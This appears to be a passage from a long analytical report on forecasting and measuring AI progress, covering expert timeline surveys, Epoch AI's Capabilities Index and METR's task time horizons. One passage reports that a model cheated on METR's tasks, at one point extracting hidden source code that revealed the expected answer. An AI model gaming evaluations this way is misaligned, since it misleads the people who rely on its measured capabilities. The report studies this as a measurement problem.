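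Grace and colleagues don't know why people answered the questions about tasks and occupations differently. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science will continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

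Researchers' forecasts also differ greatly depending on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely it was within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers from 2023. For AI that could do all tasks, the median person in the first group put the 50% chance 20 years away. In the second group, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

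Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations and used the median instead of the mean, which gave a 50% chance by 2073. The same survey can therefore give a date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on which question one quotes and how one combines the answers. He says journalists and others have reported the 2047 date, for tasks, far more often than the 2116 date, for occupations.

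He recommends giving a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single year. The researchers disagree more than this range suggests. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts about AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". This forecast is about AI's effects on society and doesn't include a date for human-level AI.

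*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, strongly criticized a question in the panel's first survey. The question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. The critic argued that offering no scenario close to stagnation could push people towards expecting more progress. One of the survey's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

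The second criticism was about how the institute reported the answers. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but it presented the average answer of 23% for rapid progress as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two figures can be very different. A forecaster who is 51% sure that a volcano will erupt should predict that close to 100% of volcanologists will later say it did, because they will nearly all agree once it has happened. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

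Estimates also depend on how human-level AI is defined. Surveys with stricter definitions put it decades away, but some researchers think it already exists under a looser one. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked a small sample of 103 AI researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% said that such a system already exists and another 24.3% expected one within two years, but 52.4% thought that reaching this level requires a fundamental breakthrough.

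### What the answers are good for

Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. People who expect fast progress may also be more likely to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this as one of the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

Repeated surveys with the same wording can still show when opinion changes. The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but this did not seem to affect the answers much. Researchers' views on particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were given earlier dates and 11 later ones, and the average shift was only one year. The date for all tasks probably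 moved so much further because researchers were reacting to their general impression of the new chatbots.

Surveying the same people twice rules out a change in who answered as the reason for a shift in forecasts. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with 49 people from the 2016 survey. The group's median date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, even though AI performance on many individual tasks had improved quickly in those years. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

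For a government deciding which possibilities to prepare for, the spread of answers in the surveys matters more than the median. In 2023 researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. A probability that high could justify planning even if 2047 or 2116 were the better central estimate.

A survey of researchers may not independently confirm a trend in test scores, because researchers see the same scores and may have extrapolated from them. A survey adds more when it draws on knowledge that the scores leave out, such as which problems in a subfield nobody knows how to approach. Asking about specific tasks in the next few years also helps, because people can soon check the answers.

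## Whether many tests can be joined into one scale

Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a longer record has to combine many of them. Epoch AI tries to do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index is meant to rate general systems the way Elo rates chess programs, in units that are the same size for weak and strong models.

### How the joining works

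The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how capable the model is and how difficult the benchmark is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. With a slope of 1, this is Rasch's formula from psychological testing. Ho and colleagues applied it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions because results for single questions are often unavailable.

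Suppose two models take a benchmark with a slope of 1 and score 88% and 27%. Since σ(2) is 88%, the first model's capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Since σ(−1) is 27%, the second model's capability is 1 unit below it. So the two models are 3 units apart.

Now suppose someone writes a harder test, also with a slope of 1. The model that scored 88% on the old test scores only 12% on the new one, so the new test's difficulty is 2 units above that model. A newer model scores 50%, which puts it level with the new test. It is therefore 2 units ahead of the model that took both tests and 5 units ahead of the weakest model, even though it and the weakest model never took the same test.

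This calculation needs the right slope for the new test. If the slope were 2, a score of 12% would mean a gap of 1 unit, and the newer model's lead would shrink from 2 units to 1. To estimate the slope, researchers need at least two models that took both tests. Suppose another model scored 73% on the old test, which puts it 1 unit behind the model that scored 88%. It should score about 5% on the new test if the slope is 1, and about 2% if the slope is 2. The newer model's estimated lead therefore depends on a difference of about 3 percentage points in a weaker model's score.

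More overlap makes the estimates less fragile. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They computed the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores.

The slopes differ a lot. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a coding benchmark, with ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 points to do the same on ARC-AGI.

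A single capability number for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, although Ho and colleagues had fitted it to the same scores. Predicting a measure that was not used in the fit is a better test. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75%.

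### The record since 2023

The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The score of 167 comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The other values in the table come from the edition Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, which gives GPT-4 a slightly higher score.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
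| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Its later analysis separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from other models. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best of the others by 6. The trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, gives a score of 165.3 on the date GPT-6 Astra was released, and Astra scored slightly above that.

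The evidence for slower growth before 2024 is weak. In the data behind the 90% figure, the interval for GPT-4 ran from 114.6 to 132.7. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of that range, the best score rose by 12 points a year, rather than 3, between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there was little acceleration. The interval in the September 2026 edition is narrower, and its lower end gives growth of about 7 points a year, still only half the later rate.

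Ho and colleagues tested how reliably their method could detect a change of pace. In artificial scores where progress suddenly doubled in speed, it usually detected the change within two to three months. But in artificial scores with no change, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A detection should therefore multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6. In the real data, they found that growth became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

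The estimated change also came five months before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for it. Either the estimate is off by a few months or something else contributed.

### The choice of curve

The gaps between models depend on the choice of the logistic curve. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88.1% and 98.2% on one benchmark. On the logistic curve, each step is 2 units, so progress is steady. On the normal curve, which has a very similar shape, the first step is 1.18 units and the second is 0.92, so progress slows down. Critics of the index point out that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well as the logistic one.

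In Epoch AI's defence, such curves differ mainly near 0 and 100%, and every model on the index has several scores in the middle range. So a different curve would change some comparisons between closely ranked models, but probably not the overall picture. Costa's finding that MMLU and MMLU-Pro nearly match in log-odds is also weak evidence for the logistic curve.

The assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from its position and slope, is harder to defend. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets 25%. The formula puts such a model 1.1 units below the test's difficulty, however weak it is. On a test with mistakes in its answer key, even a perfect model would score below 100%. Testers can correct for guessing and for known errors, but not for every difference in shape. If researchers drop the assumption entirely, they can still rank the models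 but not say how far apart they are. The equal units therefore come from an assumption, as Michell said of psychological tests.

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The formula, like Rasch's, supports only the narrower claim that on any one benchmark, every 10-point gain multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by the same factor.

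### Arbitrary numbers and shifting scores

The scores fit equally well if one adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by a constant and divides the slopes by it, so researchers have to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of about 2.7. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

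As with temperature scales, this choice doesn't affect comparisons of pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the old scale and are 20 points apart on the new one, so one old unit equals about 24 points. GPT-4 was 1.05 old units below GPT-5, which converts to an ECI of 125, close to the published value. Percentages do depend on the choice: GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the new scale and 46% higher on the old one.

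A model's score can also change without any new results for that model, because Epoch AI re-estimates everything together whenever it adds data. In an earlier edition, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. Both leads were well within the margins of error, so the index is a poor guide to which of two models with close scores is better. A November 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, describes a new way of calculating the index that is meant to estimate uncertainty better and allow direct comparisons between models.

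### Tests made for current models

People design new benchmarks to separate the best current models from the rest, which can affect the benchmarks' slopes as well as their difficulty. Critics have found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. On a steep test, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. If the index did not properly allow for the difference in slopes, the steeper tests would make progress appear to accelerate in 2024 even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

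The formula includes a slope for each test, so a large gain on a steep test does not automatically count as a large gain in capability. But this correction depends on accurate slope estimates. When Ho and colleagues fitted the formula, they added a penalty for extreme values, which prevents sparse data from producing extreme estimates but can also cause the formula to underestimate steep slopes. Critics found that, without the penalty, the slopes for newer tests were about twice as steep as those for older ones, not 1.5 times. If the larger ratio were right, the index would overstate gains on newer tests by a third relative to gains on older ones. A simple correction would then reduce a 90% acceleration to about 40%.

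That calculation treats the slopes estimated without the penalty as correct, but they may be exaggerated. The current method in Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the data to estimate how much slopes vary, which should help, but it cannot fully make up for missing data. A score near zero shows that a test is too hard for a model, but not by how much. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them.

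### School tests for different ages

Education researchers have the same problem with vertical scaling, which means putting tests for children of different ages on one scale. An eight-year-old and a twelve-year-old can't usefully take the same maths test, so researchers link tests for neighbouring ages, for instance by including some of the same questions in both. The method they then use can affect whether children seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older.

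Suppose the average ten-year-old does better than 84% of eight-year-olds, and the average twelve-year-old does better than 69% of ten-year-olds. If abilities at each age follow a normal curve, the first lead is one standard deviation of eight-year-olds' abilities, and the second is half a standard deviation of ten-year-olds' abilities. If eight-year-olds and ten-year-olds are equally spread out, children learned half as much in the second period as in the first. If ten-year-olds are twice as spread out, children learned the same amount in both periods. If they are three times as spread out, learning sped up. The percentages are the same in all three cases, so researchers need some other way to decide how the spread changes with age.

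For AI, the corresponding uncertainty is about the slopes of the tests. Schools also have much better data, with perhaps hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils answering each one. The ECI uses a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred models, and it treats each benchmark as a single question. If vertical scaling is still disputed even with schools' data, the ECI's estimate of a change of pace should have a wider margin of error than its published intervals, which assume the formula is correct.

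### The shift towards maths and coding

The subjects of the tests have changed too. Many benchmarks released since 2024 are about maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, which AI companies have also worked hard to improve. If models gained 20 points a year in maths and 5 in everything else, an index that weighted the two equally would rise by 12.5 points a year. If new benchmarks increased the weight of maths to 80%, the index would rise by 17, although models would not be improving any faster at either.

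Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably favour maths and reasoning. They also note that the benchmarks' weights are partly accidental. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count roughly twice, even though the questions and answers were the same.

The usual defence of a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two components account for most of the differences in scores. One is close to what the index measures. He called the other "Claudiness", because it combines strong coding with weaker vision and maths, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models. This is good evidence that a single ranking is reasonable, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because changing the mix of tests can alter the trend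 even when abilities are closely related.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, and puts each on the same scale as the general index. A maths score of 160 means only that the model does as well on maths benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The separate indices therefore can't show whether maths has improved faster than other abilities.

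### Epoch AI's checks on other data

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in three other measures: METR's time horizon, an index built from maths questions, and an index built from a newer version of WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a particular date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following months.

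Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. For these three measures, one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not determine the exact rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

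These measures are not independent. The maths index and the ECI share several benchmarks, so their agreement adds little evidence. METR's result adds more because it uses its own tasks, but METR also combined different sets of tasks, which could have introduced a similar distortion. All three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and maths. Epoch AI warns that companies can train models especially well on such tasks because a computer can check the answers, and that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

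WeirdML is the only one of the four that uses a single benchmark throughout, and it shows no acceleration. This is what one would expect if joining tests had created the acceleration, but a real acceleration could also be missing from WeirdML, for two reasons. The acceleration may be confined to what companies trained models for, and they have not focused their training on WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The WeirdML record also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change could easily fail to show up in it.

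### Telling faster progress from sharper tests

None of these objections gives much reason to doubt the general upward trend. Models ten or more points apart are very likely ranked in the right order, and higher scores have arrived too steadily for a long stall to be likely. The acceleration in 2024 is probably real for maths and programming, where the time horizon also supports it. It is much less certain how large the acceleration was or whether it extends to other abilities.

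A better test would use the same questions for the entire period. Researchers could write one large set that ranges from very easy to very hard and covers many subjects, then give it to models from 2022 to 2026 with the same instructions, tools and computation. Many older models can still be run because their developers published them. A forecaster would still have to choose a scale for the results, but newer and steeper tests could no longer cause a break in 2024. If the break still appeared on a range of reasonable scales, that would be strong evidence that progress had sped up.

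Some checks would need only existing data. Researchers could recalculate the index giving each subject the same weight in every year, or estimate the slopes of newer benchmarks from more older models. Results for single questions would also help, because researchers could check whether the questions in a benchmark follow the curve that the formula assumes. For Epoch AI, the main obstacle is a shortage of benchmarks that work for both early and recent models, and it would particularly like to add benchmarks outside programming and maths.

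## Whether task length is a sound measure of capability

The units of the ECI come from a statistical formula, so nobody can say in everyday terms what a ten-point difference means. METR's unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task, comes from outside the tests. Minutes and hours are easy to understand, and one scale can cover tasks that take seconds and tasks that take days. But the results depend on which people METR times, whether AI finds longer tasks harder in a regular way, and whether the test has enough long tasks to measure the best models.

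### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested AI models on 170 tasks from three groups.

| Group | Tasks | Time people need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
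| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Difficult engineering for machine learning research |

METR had skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists attempt most of the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

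The AI models then tried each task about eight times, and a program judged whether they had succeeded. For each model, METR fitted the curve

P = σ(β(log h − log t)).

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time people need for it, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so P is 50%. The formula resembles Rasch's, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but METR bases difficulty on how long people take instead of estimating it from the test-takers' results.

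Suppose a model has a horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms. On a task half as long, its chance of success is σ(0.6), or 65%. For an 80% chance, the value inside σ has to be 1.386, so the task's length must be halved 1.386/0.6, or 2.31, times. The 80% horizon is therefore 240/2^2.31, or about 48 minutes.

The gap can be larger for real models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. This corresponds to a slope of about 0.4.

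METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for five hours.

### The record and its revisions

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR released a new version of the test and remeasured some of the models. The table shows both sets of results.

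| Model | Date | Original version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
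| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added May 2026 | – | at least 16 hours | – |

For the new version of its task suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old ones were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. But GPT-4's horizons went down while newer models' horizons went up, which made the trend steeper. The number of doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 rose from 4.7 to 5.9. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

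METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of this variation was chance, as only o3 and GPT-4o, of the five models METR compared, had significantly different scores. Both did better with the old software.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to four to six weeks of progress at the rates METR had measured.

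How METR treats cheating can matter much more. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts. The highest value is over four doublings above the lowest, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate METR has measured.

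Each obvious way to treat cheating has a flaw. Counting an attempt that involved cheating as a failure assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving the attempt out avoids both assumptions, but if models cheat mostly on hard tasks, the remaining attempts will make them look more capable than they are.

### The shortage of long tasks

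A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that to find it. But the tasks in the original test mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January 2026 version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

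The curve's gentle slope makes the shortage worse. With a slope of 0.4, doubling a task's length near the horizon lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points. A five-point error in the measured success rate can therefore change the estimated horizon by around 40%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She works at METR and considers the test nearly saturated.

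In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies that METR has run out of hard tasks only if 50% success is enough. The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and even more at 95%. He also objects that a 50% success rate is no evidence of reliability, and the 50% horizon does make AI look more dependable than it is. For the models in the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

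Time horizons are hard to measure at much higher success rates. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

METR has also tried measuring capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on AI and spending on people produce the same improvement. On smaller budgets, AI produces more improvement. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model as fast as possible, and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

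This method has no pass mark, so METR doesn't need a new set of longer tasks every time models improve. But the method still needs a comparison with humans. METR used interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved to estimate that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, a figure it considers very uncertain.

### Whose time counts

The same task can take different people very different amounts of time. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Eight hours of a contractor's work might therefore take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. METR recommends thinking of the horizon as the time a task would take a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

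In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR also used only the times from successful attempts, which can distort the results. Almost half of the attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and if the people who would have needed longest were the most likely to give up, the recorded times are too short.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much these problems matter. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the doubling time stays the same.

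The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would affect the trend. If those people worked twice as fast as the others, the longest tasks would look half as long as they should, and the trend would show one doubling too few.

Kwa and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source software projects. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The human times were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code, which may have understated how long the easier problems take. Weaker models mostly solve easier problems, so their horizons would also be too short, and growth would look too fast.

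### Whether each doubling is an equal gain

A more basic objection is that the time a task takes people may be the wrong measure of its difficulty for AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care METR took over its tasks but call the premise that human time measures difficulty flawed. Some things that take a person seconds, such as circling the r's in "strawberry", have been hard for language models. On METR's tasks, though, human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. This supports using human time for software tasks like METR's, but not for everything people do.

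Even if longer tasks are reliably harder, each extra hour may not reflect the same gain in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Measured in hours, that step was larger than all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. The same is true of any step that more than doubles the horizon, so few people would treat hours as a direct measure of ability. Measured in doublings, the step was 1.2, compared with 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

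METR's formula, too, treats each doubling of the horizon as an equal step, because it uses the horizon's logarithm. Suppose each extra level of difficulty doubles the time people need, and the best AI gains two levels every year. Its horizon will then quadruple every year. Exponential growth in time horizons is therefore compatible with linear growth in ability. Michell found the same ambiguity in Rasch's formula.

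A defender of the time horizon can argue that it is useful in itself to know how long a task AI can complete. An employer who wants to know whether AI can complete a day's programming task doesn't need a unit of ability. But measuring tasks in hours cannot establish whether AI's ability is improving exponentially.

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

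Nguyen and Fithian's curve was better than METR's at predicting results that they had left out of the fit. This is good evidence that doublings are not all equal, even as a measure of success on METR's own tasks. They do not dispute that the horizons themselves have grown exponentially.

The ECI gives some support to measuring progress in doublings of task length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to about five ECI points, though he thinks such measures greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. The ECI has recently risen by 15 points a year, which implies a doubling every four months, close to the pace on METR's test.

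### The change of pace in 2024

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth in the length of tasks AI can complete at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in METR's data, but part of it could come from the tasks used in the measurements.

METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection than the rest, and Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jump at around one minute, where the two collections meet. The horizons of models before GPT-4 depend mainly on the short tasks, while those of later models depend mainly on the longer ones. If a minute of human time doesn't correspond to the same difficulty in both collections, the trend could bend when the horizons start to depend on the longer tasks.

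To check this, Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks, fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 and extended it backwards. The extended trend agreed with the record since 2019, although growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period. The join between the collections therefore probably didn't create the long-run trend. But this check dates from 2025, so it covers only the beginning of the faster period.

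The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is another possible cause of the acceleration, because a small gain in ability can carry a model across it. GPT-4 was in this stretch in March 2023, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. If the flat stretch had caused the whole acceleration, growth should have slowed once models left it.

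Instead, growth sped up. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Even using the lower bound of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, the later doubling time is less than five months. So the flat stretch may have exaggerated the first part of the acceleration, but it can't explain the rest.

### Ord's half-life model

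The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler explanation of why AI fails at long tasks. Suppose that for every minute of human work a task contains, an AI has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the attempt. Its chance of completing the task then falls in the same way as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

P = 2^(−t/h).

As in METR's formula, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. Here h is also a half-life, so each additional h minutes of work halves the chance of success. The table compares the two curves for a model with a four-hour horizon, using a slope of 0.6 for METR's curve.

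| Length of task | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |

If Ord is right, long tasks are hard because they offer more opportunities to fail, and a model doesn't need any special ability to complete them. Doubling the horizon would mean halving the failure rate per minute. Steady doubling would be the same kind of progress as the steady halving of errors on ImageNet.

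METR's results don't fit the simplest version of this model, in which the failure rate is constant, very well. That version predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR found that it was between a quarter and a sixth for most AI models in the 2025 paper, and less than a tenth for Claude Opus 4.5.

Results on individual tasks show that a model's success depends on more than task length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original test. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same failure rate per minute, it should have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 7% of these tasks.

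The failure rate therefore differs a lot between tasks of the same length. This also explains why METR's curve falls more gently than Ord's, since some long tasks happen to be easy for a model and some short ones are hard. The failure rate could still be constant within each task, with a different half-life for each.

Models can also recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. Longer horizons may therefore come from better recovery as well as fewer mistakes.

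METR's definition of a long task also excludes the simplest chains of independent steps, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### METR's report of November 2026

By September 2026, METR was using other kinds of tasks alongside its usual software problems. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to judge whether it could dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The tasks included a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments for which METR had ratings.

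In METR's broader update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

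In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

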